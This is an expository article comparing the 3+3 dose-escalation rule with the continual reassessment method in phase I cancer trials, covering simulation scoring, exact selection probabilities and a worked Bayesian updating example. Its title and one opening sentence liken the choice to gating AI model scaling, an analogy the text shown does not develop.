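# The 3+3 design and the continual reassessment method: what simulations show, and what they imply for gating AI scaling

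## What a dose-escalation trial looks for, and how a design is scored

A phase I cancer trial is usually the first test in people of a new drug or drug combination. Its main purpose is to find the dose that later trials will use to test whether the drug works. The investigators start with a low dose, watch a few patients for serious side effects, and then decide whether the next patients should get more, the same or less. The trial's dose-escalation design is the procedure for making that decision. The traditional design, the 3+3, is a simple counting rule. The best-known alternative, the continual reassessment method (CRM), dates from 1990 and relies on a statistical model. Statisticians have compared the two mostly by simulation. An AI developer deciding whether to train a larger model faces a similar choice between a threshold set in advance and a forecast fitted to earlier results.

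### The ladder of doses

Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe the typical trial as small, without a comparison group, and open to patients whose cancer has progressed despite standard treatment. Investigators don't yet know how much of the drug people can tolerate, so they choose a cautious starting dose based on animal data. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of rViscumin, a protein tested against solid tumours, in which the first patient received 1 percent of the highest dose that dogs had tolerated. After the starting dose, investigators move up through dose levels set in advance. Traditionally, the dose first doubles, then rises by 67, 50 and 40 percent, and after that by 30 to 35 percent at a time. In a review of 197 phase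 I trials cited by Wheeler and colleagues, the median trial explored five levels.

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect serious enough, by the trial's own definition, to count against raising the dose. Investigators write the definition before the trial starts, usually in terms of a standard severity scale, and they usually count only side effects in the first cycle or two of treatment, which lasts a matter of weeks. The rViscumin investigators counted any blood-related event of grade 4 and any other event of grade 3 or above, except nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could quickly control. Applying this definition still required judgement. The trial's safety committee at first counted one patient's severe weakness as a DLT, then reversed that decision many patients later because the weakness had passed within the day. Simulations don't involve this kind of judgement, because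 each simulated patient either has a DLT or does not.

Investigators look for a dose at which an acceptable share of patients have a DLT. Le Tourneau and colleagues put this share, the target toxicity rate, at 20 to 33 percent in most trials. The target depends on the disease, the patients' condition and what other treatments exist, and some trials have set it as high as 40 percent.

Behind every trial stands a dose-toxicity curve, the true probability of a DLT at each dose, which both designs assume to rise as the dose rises. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose true DLT rate is closest to the target. An invented ladder of five doses, with a target of 0.25, makes this concrete:

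| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DLT rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The MTD here is dose 3, but clinical usage of the term varies. According to Le Tourneau and colleagues, American investigators use it for the highest dose at which no more than 33 percent of patients have a DLT, which is also dose 3 given the ladder's true rates. European and Japanese investigators use it for the lowest dose at which at least 33 percent of patients have a DLT, which is dose 4, and then recommend the level below. Both conventions send dose 3 on to phase II, but a reader who compares published MTDs across continents can easily be off by one level.

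In a real trial nobody knows the true DLT rates in the second row of the table, and small groups of patients give poor estimates of them. If six patients receive dose 3, there is about an 18 percent chance that none has a DLT, which would make the dose look harmless, and about a 17 percent chance that three or more do, which would make it look far too strong.

### What each error costs

A trial can give its own patients the wrong doses, and it can recommend the wrong dose at the end. Doses that are too high harm the trial's patients directly, and a recommended dose that is too high can harm later patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its guidance to drug companies, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), that companies often carry the MTD forward into the trials that support approval, so an unnecessarily high dose can reach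 the drug's label. Patients who tolerate that dose badly may have to stop taking a drug that was helping them, may tolerate later treatments less well, and in some cases may die sooner.

Doses that are too low also do harm, though it is harder to see. A patient whose cancer is growing despite standard treatment spends weeks on a dose that may do nothing. Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008) warn in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Continual Reassessment Method* that if the final recommended dose is too low, phase II patients receive suboptimal and possibly ineffective doses. A drug that works at a higher dose could then fail its efficacy trial.

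A design can easily avoid overdosing patients by underdosing them, or the reverse. For example, a design that kept every patient at dose 1 would avoid overdoses by giving everyone too little, so no single number can rank two designs.

### The two designs in brief

Under the 3+3 design, investigators treat three patients at a dose, sometimes three more, and move up a level unless two or more of those patients have a DLT. If two or more do, the investigators stop raising the dose and recommend a lower one, usually the next level down.

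Under the CRM, investigators begin with a guess at the DLT rate of every dose. After each patient or group of patients, they refit a dose-toxicity model to all the results so far and give the next patients the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target. At the end of the trial, they recommend the dose whose estimated rate is then closest to the target.

The counting rule is much easier to explain to a hospital team. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suspected this might be the only reason the vast majority of phase I trials still used such rules.

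### How a simulation study works

It is hard to judge a design from completed trials. The true curve is still unknown when a trial ends, so nobody can be certain that the recommendation was right, and each trial uses only one design. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true curve, so they can check each recommendation against it and run any number of designs on it.

The analyst begins by choosing a true DLT rate for every dose, and this set of rates is called a scenario. For each simulated patient, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records a DLT if the number falls below the true rate at that patient's dose. The design uses only these recorded outcomes, not the true rates, to choose doses.

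One run of the 3+3 design on the five-dose ladder might go as follows. The draws for three patients at dose 1 are 0.61, 0.34 and 0.88. None is below the true rate of 0.05, so there is no DLT, and the next three patients get dose 2. Their draws are 0.47, 0.92 and 0.15, all above 0.10, so the trial moves to dose 3. The draws there are 0.72, 0.08 and 0.51, and the 0.08 is a DLT. Three more patients at the same dose have draws of 0.39, 0.66 and 0.83, with no further DLT, so the trial moves to dose 4. The draws there are 0.12, 0.57 and 0.29. Two are below the true rate of 0.40, so there are two DLTs and escalation stops. The recommendation is dose 3, and the analyst records a correct selection, 15 patients and three DLTs.

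With other random draws, the same design can fail on the same ladder. There is about a 16 percent chance that at least two of the first three patients at dose 3 have a DLT, and the trial then ends by recommending dose 2 or lower. One run therefore gives almost no information about how good a design is, so the analyst simulates many trials and counts the results. Iasonos and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each scenario. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, ran 10,000 for each pairing of a rule-based design with a curve. For a design that is right about half the time, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 runs and 1 point with 10,000. A two-point gap between designs in a study with 1,000 runs is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

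Running more simulations does not, however, correct a one-sided choice of scenarios. Wheeler and colleagues advise analysts to include scenarios in which each dose in turn is the MTD, one in which even the lowest dose is too toxic, one in which the highest is still well tolerated, and any others that clinicians find plausible. Iasonos and colleagues used eight scenarios, three with five doses and five with eight, and moved the MTD between the low, middle and high levels. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues kept the MTD at the third dose, with a true DLT rate of 0.20, and set the rate at the fourth dose to 0.71, 0.42 or 0.34. Every design they tested picked the right dose less often as the gap between the two rates narrowed, so an analyst can make a design look better by choosing scenarios with a wide gap.

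A design's score also depends on the target DLT rate. Investigators using the 3+3 design never state a target, but the rule tends to settle on doses with a DLT rate of about 0.20, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set the rate at the MTD to 0.20. When a study sets the target at 0.33, the 3+3 design scores worse partly because it was not designed to find a dose with that rate.

### The measures

Statisticians call the results of such a study a design's operating characteristics. The main one is the percentage of correct selection (PCS), the share of simulated trials that end by naming the true MTD. PCS counts all wrong doses equally, so on the five-dose ladder, a trial that names dose 2, with a DLT rate of 0.10, scores no better than one that names dose 5, with a rate of 0.55. In one scenario that Iasonos and colleagues used, the top two doses had true rates of 0.24 and 0.28 against a target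 of 0.25. Only the lower dose counts as correct, though few clinicians would call choosing the other a mistake. It therefore helps to know how often a design names each dose, which Wheeler and colleagues ask analysts to report.

PCS scores only the recommendation. For the patients inside the trial, the usual measures are the shares treated at the MTD, above it (overdosing) and below it (underdosing). These terms describe the dose a patient received, not what happened afterwards. All patients at dose 4 of the ladder are overdosed, though six in ten will have no DLT. The one in twenty patients at dose 1 who will have a DLT are still underdosed. In the sample run above, 6 of the 15 patients (40%) were treated below the MTD, 6 (40%) at it and 3 (20%) above it.

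The number of DLTs per trial is hard to interpret as a measure of harm, because a higher count can come from overdosing, from a larger trial, or from treating more people at the dose the trial was looking for. The expected number is the sum, over all doses, of the number of patients treated at a dose times its true DLT rate. For the sample run that is 3 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.40, or 3.15. A design that gave dose 3, the correct dose, to all of 20 patients would overdose nobody but produce five DLTs on average.

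The last measure is the number of patients, which affects how to read the others. Under the 3+3 design, the trial's size depends on when the stopping rule is met. Under the CRM, the investigators often choose the size beforehand. When the sizes differ, the design that underdoses a smaller share of its patients can still underdose more of them. In the steepest scenario that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated, the 3+3 trials had 13 patients on average and treated 50 percent of them below the MTD, while the CRM trials had up to 21 patients and treated 44 percent below it. That is about nine people per CRM trial, compared with six or seven per 3+3 trial.

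Both figures are useful, for different purposes. A patient deciding whether to join would want the share, since it gives the chance of being assigned a low dose. An ethics committee concerned with how many people received a weak dose would want the count, though it would presumably also notice that the larger trials treated about ten people at the MTD and the smaller ones four. Trial size probably affects PCS too. More patients provide more information, so some of the accuracy of a 21-patient design may come from the extra patients rather than the model.

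### When a low dose is a weak dose

We can count patients treated below the MTD as badly served only if we assume that higher doses work better, and none of these measures includes efficacy. The designs date from the era of cytotoxic chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells. Investigators assumed that both the benefit and the toxicity of these drugs rise with the dose. If so, patients treated below the MTD lose some benefit, and those treated far below it may get none.

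The assumption often fails for the many newer drugs that act on a particular molecule in the cancer cell. The FDA notes that doses below the MTD may be about as active as the MTD with fewer side effects, or that a trial may never reach an MTD. Le Tourneau and colleagues tabulated the first human trials of 25 drugs that were later approved. All 14 trials of cytotoxic drugs stopped because of toxicity, but five of the 11 trials of targeted drugs stopped for other reasons, four because of drug levels in the body and one because the drug was already inhibiting its target. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials published from 2020 to 2022, found that nearly 98 percent set out to identify the MTD, but about 48 percent of the dose-escalation trials did not reach it.

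The FDA's *Project Optimus* aims to move companies away from the chemotherapy-era practice of choosing the highest tolerable dose, and the agency's guidance recommends randomised comparisons of several doses before approval. If a targeted drug's benefit levels off at a low dose, a patient whom a simulation would count as underdosed may have received the better dose.

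## How the 3+3 rule behaves, worked out exactly

The 3+3 design is simple enough that statisticians don't need to simulate it. If they assume a true DLT rate for each dose, they can calculate the exact chance that a trial will select a particular dose. The calculation takes a few multiplications, has no sampling error, and shows where in the trial mistakes arise.

### The rule step by step

Investigators start by treating three patients at the lowest dose. Their next step depends on how many of those patients have a DLT:

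- If none does, they move up one level and treat three patients there.
- If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose. If none of the additional three has a DLT, so that the count is one in six, they move up.
- If two or more patients at the dose have a DLT, whether among the first three or among all six, they stop raising the dose.

They repeat these steps at each new level. Practice varies once escalation has stopped. In the escalation-only version, investigators immediately name the next dose down as the MTD, even if only three patients have received it. In the version with de-escalation, they name a dose only after six patients have received it, so if just three have, they treat three more at that dose. If at most one of the six has a DLT, that dose is the MTD. Otherwise, the investigators drop another level and check again. The sample run in the previous section would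 end the same way in both versions, because six patients had already received dose 3 when the two DLTs at dose 4 stopped the escalation.

The rule doesn't specify what to do when even the lowest dose causes too many DLTs. Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, say that investigators commonly either treat the next patients at a fraction of the starting dose or close the study. The calculations below count such a trial as selecting no dose, and a trial that gets past the top dose as selecting the top dose.

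### The chance of moving past one dose

If the true DLT rate at a dose is p, a patient has no DLT with probability q = 1 − p. The trial can move past this dose in two ways.

One way is for all three of the first patients to avoid a DLT, which has probability q × q × q, or q³. The other is for exactly one of the first three to have a DLT and for none of the next three to have one. Any of the first three patients could be the one affected, so the first part has probability 3pq². The second part has probability q³, and multiplying the two gives 3pq⁵. The total is:

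chance of moving up = q³ + 3pq⁵

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the same formula. For a dose with a DLT rate of 0.25, q³ is 0.422 and 3pq⁵ is 0.178, so the chance of moving up is 0.600. The table lists this chance for other DLT rates.

| True DLT rate at the dose | No DLT in three patients | One DLT in six patients | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.116 | 0.973 |
| 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.177 | 0.906 |
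| 0.20 | 0.512 | 0.197 | 0.709 |
| 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.178 | 0.600 |
| 0.30 | 0.343 | 0.151 | 0.494 |
| 0.40 | 0.216 | 0.093 | 0.309 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.172 |

The chance of moving up falls gradually as the DLT rate rises, even though the rule looks like a sharp threshold. At a rate of 0.30, the chance that the trial continues is close to one half. Investigators looking for a dose with a rate of 0.33 would always want to move past a dose with a rate of 0.20, yet the rule stops them there in 29 percent of trials. In 17 percent of trials, it also lets them move past a dose that causes DLTs in half the patients.

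Rubinstein and Simon, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, report in their handbook chapter *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* that the rule has at least a 91 percent chance of continuing past a dose with a DLT rate below 10 percent, and at least a 92 percent chance of stopping at a dose with a rate above 60 percent. The rule therefore gives decent protection against gross errors, but it is much less dependable between those two rates, where every target an investigator would normally choose lies.

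### From one dose to the whole ladder

The true DLT rates on the invented five-dose ladder were 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, and dose 3 was the MTD. For an escalation-only trial to name dose 3, it has to move past doses 1, 2 and 3 and then stop at dose 4. The chances of moving past the first three doses are 0.973, 0.906 and 0.600. The chance of stopping at dose 4 is 1 − 0.309, or 0.691. Each group of patients is new, so these chances multiply:

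0.973 × 0.906 × 0.600 × 0.691 = 0.365

The other outcomes can be calculated the same way. The calculation for the version with de-escalation uses the same quantities but is longer, because the trial can move back down more than one dose level.

| Dose named | Multiplication for escalation only | Escalation only | With de-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.973 × 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
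| 2 | 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.400 | 0.353 | 0.388 |
| **3 (the MTD)** | 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.600 × 0.691 | **0.365** | **0.359** |
| 4 | 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.600 × 0.309 × 0.878 | 0.144 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.600 × 0.309 × 0.122 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

(The probabilities come from unrounded figures, so the last digit can differ from the product shown.)

The escalation-only version selects the true MTD in about 37 percent of trials. It selects a lower dose or no dose in about 47 percent and a higher dose in about 16 percent.

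Most trials that select too low a dose do so because they stop escalating at dose 3. A trial can select dose 3 as the MTD only after escalating past it, and the chance of that is only 60 percent, even though dose 3 is exactly on target. Even if doses 1 and 2 caused no DLTs and dose 4 caused one in every patient, the escalation-only version would be right in at most 60 percent of trials. This maximum is 71 percent when the DLT rate at the MTD is 0.20 and 43 percent when it is 0.33, whatever the DLT rates at the other doses.

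The steepest scenario Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated comes close to its 71 percent ceiling. The two doses below the MTD, with true rates of 0.01 and 0.04, rarely stop a trial, and the dose above it nearly always does. The multiplication gives the escalation-only version between a 67 and 68 percent chance of selecting the MTD, and their simulated trials gave 68 percent.

De-escalation makes the rule more cautious without making it more accurate. On the five-dose ladder, the chance of naming too high a dose falls from 16 to 13 percent, but the chance of naming too low a dose, or none, rises from 47 to 52 percent. This happens because the three extra patients can lead the investigators to reject a dose they were about to name, but can never lead them to a higher one. The average trial also grows from about 14 patients to about 16. In simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, de-escalation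 also cut the share of trials naming too high a dose, from 28 to 22 percent on the shallowest curve. The share naming the right dose changed by less than four percentage points on all three of their curves, falling on the steepest and rising slightly on the other two.

### A rule without a target

Investigators using the 3+3 design never state a target toxicity rate. They follow the same steps whether they would accept DLTs in 20 percent of patients or in 33 percent. They could change the counts, as statisticians have proposed in larger counting rules, but they would then no longer be using the 3+3.

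People who use the rule also describe its aim in different ways. MD Anderson Cancer Center's short description, *3+3 Design*, gives the aim as finding the MTD at which no more than one patient in six has a DLT. Hather and Mackey report that clinical investigators generally believe the rule finds a dose with a DLT rate between one in six and two in six (17 to 33 percent). Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, took trial protocols to be implicitly aiming for the 33rd percentile, the dose at which a third of patients would have a DLT. He pointed out that nothing in the traditional design makes it stop near that or any other percentile.

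We can still calculate the average DLT rate at the dose the rule selects, which serves as an implied target. For the five-dose ladder, we multiply each dose's true rate by the chance of selecting that dose, add the results, and divide by the chance that the trial selects a dose at all. The average is 20.5 percent for escalation only and 19.1 percent with de-escalation. Lin and Shih derived exact formulas for this quantity in 2001 and, according to Hather and Mackey, found implied targets of 19 to 29 percent on three very different dose-toxicity curves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues averaged over their own three curves and got about 17 percent for the version with de-escalation.

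Most of these figures are close to the 20 percent mentioned earlier, but they are averages over trials that select very different doses. On the five-dose ladder, the selected doses have toxicity rates from 0.05 to 0.55, and only about a third of trials select the dose at 0.25.

The spacing of the doses matters because the trial can stop at every dose on the way up. Suppose the investigators add two levels between dose 2 and dose 3, with true DLT rates of 0.15 and 0.20, and change nothing else. The MTD is still the dose with a rate of 0.25, but the chance that an escalation-only trial gets past that dose falls from 53 to 31 percent, and the chance that it names the dose falls from 37 to 21 percent. Some of this loss is harmless, since many of the trials now name the dose with a rate of 0.20, which is nearly as good. But the average DLT rate at the dose named also drops, from 20.5 to 19.0 percent.

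Storer obtained exact results by treating the trial as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each step depends only on the current state. He allowed the true MTD to lie between two dose levels, and he used the dose at which the trial stopped, rather than the dose below it, as the estimate of the MTD. On a steep curve, 38.5 percent of trials stopped at the level just below the true MTD, where the DLT rate was 27 percent, and 40.4 percent stopped at the level just above it, where the rate was 50 percent. The formula for moving up gives the same two stopping percentages if the DLT rate at the starting dose is 12 percent.

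Under today's usual convention, investigators would recommend one level lower in all of these trials. In the 40.4 percent that stopped at the 50 percent dose, they would recommend the 27 percent dose, the closest on that ladder to Storer's target. In the 38.5 percent that stopped at the 27 percent dose, they would recommend the 12 percent dose, which is far too weak. With identical patients, doses and DLTs, Storer's rule often leads to a dose above the target, while today's convention often leads to one below it. Anyone comparing published results for the 3+3 design needs to check which convention the analyst used.

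The starting dose can matter just as much. Storer also simulated 5,000 trials from each of several starting levels on a shallow curve, where even the lowest dose caused some DLTs. When trials started at the lowest level, the middle half stopped at doses with DLT rates between 15 and 27 percent. When they started six levels higher, the range was 27 to 38 percent. But when Ananthakrishnan and colleagues added up to three lower doses to their steep scenario, accuracy stayed at 67 or 68 percent.

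The difference follows from the formula. A trial has a 99.9 percent chance of moving past a dose with a DLT rate of 0.01, so extra such doses take up time and patients but rarely end the trial. The chance of moving past a dose with a rate of 0.10 is 91 percent, and three such doses in a row will stop about a quarter of trials. A cautious starting dose therefore barely reduces accuracy if it is truly harmless, but accuracy suffers when the trial has to pass through a long series of slightly toxic doses.

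### How little three patients prove

Investigators move to the next dose as soon as three patients have taken the current one without a DLT. If the true DLT rate at the current dose were 63 percent, the chance of no DLTs in three patients would be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, seeing no DLTs in three patients therefore rules out only rates above 63 percent. Using 90 percent confidence, Rubinstein and Simon conclude only that the rate is below 55 percent.

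The other counts are only slightly stronger evidence of a dose's true DLT rate. One DLT in six patients, which also moves the trial to a higher dose, is compatible with rates of up to 58 percent at 95 percent confidence. Two DLTs in three patients, which stops the trial, is compatible with rates as low as 14 percent. Taken alone, a result of no DLTs in three patients could have come from any of the five doses on the ladder.

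The rule works as well as it does because investigators start low and raise the dose one level at a time. To recommend a very toxic dose, a trial must first get past all the lower doses and then have a lucky result at the toxic one. Rubinstein and Simon estimate that, for many kinds of dose-toxicity curves, the recommended dose has about an 85 to 90 percent chance of having a true DLT rate between roughly 10 and 45 percent. On the five-dose ladder, the chance is 86 percent in either version. This is reassuring about safety, but the range is so wide that it includes doses 2, 3 and 4.

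The evidence at each step is thin partly because the investigators ignore results at other doses. Suppose that in each of two trials, three patients have just been treated at dose 3 and none had a DLT. In one trial, none of the six patients at doses 1 and 2 had a DLT. In the other, one patient in six had a DLT at each of those doses. Most people would be more worried about raising the dose in the trial with two DLTs, but under the rule both trials move to dose 4. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* describes the rule's major disadvantage as its inflexibility and this reliance on the most recent patients. Rubinstein and Simon list a related criticism, that the definition of the MTD is less precise than the data would allow.

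That criticism needs some qualification. Hather and Mackey considered re-estimating the DLT rates from all the data in a completed 3+3 trial with de-escalation, assuming only that the rate never falls as the dose rises (a method called isotonic regression). When such a trial ends, the observed DLT rate is at most one in six at every dose up to the recommended one, and at least one in three at every tested dose above it. The re-estimated rates fall on the same sides of that gap. So for any target from one in six up to, but not including, one in three, the highest dose whose estimated rate doesn't exceed the target is the dose the 3+3 rule already recommended. To improve on that recommendation after the trial, an analyst has to assume something more about the shape of the curve.

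Storer also fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the results of simulated 3+3 trials to estimate the MTD. The fit gave a usable answer in only 31 percent of trials on his steep dose-toxicity curve and 47 percent on a shallower one, so he dropped the approach for this design. The fit fails, for instance, when no patient below a certain dose has a DLT and every patient above it does, because infinitely many curves then describe the data equally well. It also fails when the observed DLT rate doesn't rise with the dose. Most of Storer's alternative designs, which chose doses differently during the trial, gave usable fits in over 90 percent of trials once they had 24 patients or more. The fit therefore fails so often on 3+3 data partly because of which doses the patients receive and partly because the trials treat so few patients.

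### The case for the rule

Jaki and colleagues suspect that such rules survive only because they are easy to explain, but Hather and Mackey attribute the popularity of the 3+3 to its past performance and freedom from model assumptions as well as to its simplicity and how easily clinical centres can run it. They concede that some of its properties would make a trained statistician uncomfortable, but judge that it has served drug development relatively well.

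The 3+3 rule doesn't require a mathematical function relating dose to toxicity, which is a real advantage in a first trial in people. *AplusB*, which presents a web application for working out the properties of counting rules, identifies this as their main appeal. Investigators don't have to guess the DLT rates before the trial, so a bad guess can't mislead them later. They also need no software, and any doctor or nurse on the trial can check a decision by counting the DLTs among at most six patients.

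The 3+3 rule also lets investigators choose the doses as they go, without any adjustment, because it uses only the count at the current dose. According to Hather and Mackey, investigators are often reluctant to fix the whole dose ladder before anyone has taken the drug, because animal studies can be poor guides to toxicity in people. They prefer to set the first dose and then decide on each increase after seeing the side effects so far. Most comparisons with newer designs, and the calculations in this section, assume a ladder fixed in advance, so they don't account for the benefit of this flexibility.

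A trial can also treat more than six patients at the MTD. Hather and Mackey note that it has become common to treat another 12 to 18 at the chosen dose before planning phase II. This could reveal that the dose is too toxic, but it would help less if the trial had stopped too low, because the extra patients all receive the low dose. They knew of no study of how this practice changes the design's performance.

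The rule is also simple enough that its worst case can be worked out. Hather and Mackey asked how likely the version with de-escalation is, at most, to select a dose with a DLT rate of v or more. The probability is highest on a ladder where all doses below some level are completely harmless and every dose from that level up has a rate of exactly v. The trial is then certain to reach the first bad dose, and the doses above it are as unlikely as possible to send the trial back down.

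To calculate the chance of this mistake, let s be the probability of stopping at a dose with rate v when the investigators first test it. Let g be the probability of moving past it with no DLTs in three patients but then rejecting it when three more patients receive it on the way down. The chance that the trial ends up back among the harmless doses is s/(1 − g), so the chance that it names a bad dose is:

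worst-case chance = 1 − s/(1 − g)

When v is 0.25, s is 0.400 and g is 0.066, which gives a worst case of 57 percent, although many trials would regard a rate of 0.25 as acceptable. The worst case falls to 35 percent for a rate of 0.35 or more, and to 12 percent for a rate of 0.50 or more. So before the first patient is treated, an ethics committee can know that the trial has at most a 12 percent chance of recommending a dose that would cause a DLT in at least half of patients, provided that the true rate rises with the dose and the investigators follow the rule. This limit doesn't depend on a forecast of the curve. Hather and Mackey thought that similar limits for more advanced designs would be useful but saw no obvious way to derive them.

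## How the continual reassessment method chooses each dose

Under the 3+3 rule, investigators stop using the results from a dose once they have moved past it. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed the CRM, which keeps using every result, in *Continual Reassessment Method*. They argued that the overall shape of the dose-toxicity curve is of little interest in such a trial, so the model only has to be roughly right near the target.

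O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, explain that each patient should get the dose the investigators would have recommended if the trial had ended just before that patient joined. The reason is partly ethical. Only future patients would benefit from the extra precision gained by choosing doses to learn as much as possible about the curve, and they write that accepted ethical standards rule out choosing a patient's dose on those grounds.

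### The skeleton and the model

Before the trial, the investigators guess the DLT rate at every dose. These guesses, called the skeleton, may come from animal studies, trials of similar drugs or clinical opinion, and they must rise from each dose to the next. The example below uses the skeleton 0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55 with a target of 0.25, so the investigators expect dose 3 to be the MTD. *Continual Reassessment Method*, Brock's guide to his trial-design software, takes the same numbers from a textbook by Ying Kuen Cheung.

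The model then corrects all five guesses with a single number, θ (theta):

DLT rate at dose i = (skeleton value at dose i)^θ

If θ is 1, the skeleton is exactly right. Because the skeleton values lie between 0 and 1, a smaller θ raises every rate and a larger θ lowers every rate. Here are the rates for three values of θ:

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 (more toxic than expected) | 0.224 | 0.346 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.742 |
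| θ = 1 (as expected) | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
| θ = 2 (less toxic than expected) | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.160 | 0.303 |

The five rates always rise or fall together, so a DLT at one dose raises the estimates at all of them. For any one dose, some value of θ will match the true rate, but usually no single value matches all five.

The amount of drug in milligrams doesn't appear in the formula. In the original version, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher gave each dose a label x and wrote its DLT rate as [(tanh x + 1)/2]^θ. The bracketed part is the skeleton value, so this is the same model in different notation. Many later versions write the exponent as e^α, which lets α take any value. Others replace the power formula with an S-shaped logistic curve.

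Once the investigators have fixed the skeleton and the target, each value of θ points to one dose as the MTD. The boundary between two neighbouring doses is the value of θ at which one rate is as far below the target as the other is above it. For this skeleton and a target of 0.25, the ranges are:

| Value of θ | Below 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.82 to 1.24 | 1.24 to 1.89 | Above 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
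| Implied MTD | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |

The trial therefore doesn't need to pin θ down exactly. It only needs to find the right range.

### From the results to the next dose

The investigators also need a prior, which states how plausible they find each value of θ before the trial. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher suggested an exponential prior, e^(−θ), which has a mean of 1. O'Quigley and Conaway caution that this prior could produce "alarming" behaviour when other analysts used it in more complicated trials. They describe a more neutral prior that gives each range in the table above the same total weight, so that no dose is favoured at the start.

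After each patient or group, the investigators update the prior in four steps.

1. For each value of θ, they calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of all the results so far if that value were true. A patient with a DLT contributes the model's DLT rate at the dose they received, and a patient without one contributes 1 minus that rate. The likelihood is the product of these contributions over all patients at all doses.
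2. They multiply each likelihood by the prior weight of that θ, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the updated plausibility of each θ.
3. They estimate the DLT rate at each dose by averaging the model's rates over the values of θ, using the posterior weights.
4. They give the next patients the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

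When the trial ends, the investigators repeat the same steps once and recommend the dose they would have given the next patient.

In symbols, write pᵢ for the skeleton value at dose i, tᵢ for the number of patients with a DLT there, and nᵢ for the number treated there. Then:

likelihood of θ = product over all doses of (pᵢ^θ)^tᵢ × (1 − pᵢ^θ)^(nᵢ − tᵢ)

posterior weight of θ = prior weight × likelihood ÷ the sum of these products over all θ

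estimated DLT rate at dose i = sum over all θ of posterior weight × pᵢ^θ

In a real trial θ can take any positive value, so the sums become integrals and a computer evaluates them. If θ can take only three values, the whole calculation fits on a page.

### A worked example

Suppose θ can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, with prior weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. So far, none of three patients has had a DLT at dose 1, none of three at dose 2, and two of six at dose 3.

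If θ is 1, the DLT rates at these doses are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.25. The likelihood is:

0.95³ × 0.88³ × 0.25² × 0.75⁴ = 0.857 × 0.681 × 0.0198 = 0.01155

The same calculation for the other two values of θ completes the table:

| θ | Prior weight | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00204 | 0.00051 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01155 | 0.00578 | 0.82 |
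| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00287 | 0.00072 | 0.10 |

The results have made both extreme values of θ less plausible. It would be surprising to see six patients in a row without a DLT at doses 1 and 2 if θ were 0.5, or two DLTs in six patients at dose 3 if θ were 2.

The estimated rate at dose 3 is 0.07 × 0.500 + 0.82 × 0.250 + 0.10 × 0.063, or about 0.25. The estimates for doses 2 and 4 are 0.13 and 0.39. Dose 3 has the estimated rate closest to the target, so the next patients also receive dose 3.

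To save computing time, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher averaged θ itself and put the average into the formula. Here the average is 1.07, which gives rates of 0.10, 0.23 and 0.38 at doses 2, 3 and 4 and leads to the same decision.

The next table shows the trial from the beginning, on the assumption that the investigators treat patients in groups of three, start at dose 1 and never skip an untried dose on the way up. Each of the two groups treated at dose 3 had one DLT.

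| Latest result | Estimate at dose 2 | Estimate at dose 3 | Estimate at dose 4 | Closest to target | Next dose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 of 3 at dose 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 of 3 at dose 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 4 (narrowly) | 3 |
| 1 of 3 at dose 3 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 of 3 more at dose 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 3 | 3 |

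Investigators using the 3+3 rule would have given these 12 patients the same doses. The designs first differ at the thirteenth patient. Two of the six patients at dose 3 had DLTs, so the 3+3 rule stops the escalation and returns to dose 2, while the CRM stays at dose 3.

### Where any gain comes from

Part of this disagreement arises because the continual reassessment method has a target DLT rate and the 3+3 rule does not. The target here is 25 percent, and the observed rate is 33 percent at dose 3 and zero at dose 2. Investigators who used no model and chose the dose with the observed rate closest to the target would also stay at dose 3.

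The model pools results across doses. If the investigators in the example had ignored the six patients at doses 1 and 2, the estimate at dose 3 would have been 0.31 instead of 0.25. The good results at the lower doses reduce the estimate because they are also evidence that the drug is not unusually toxic.

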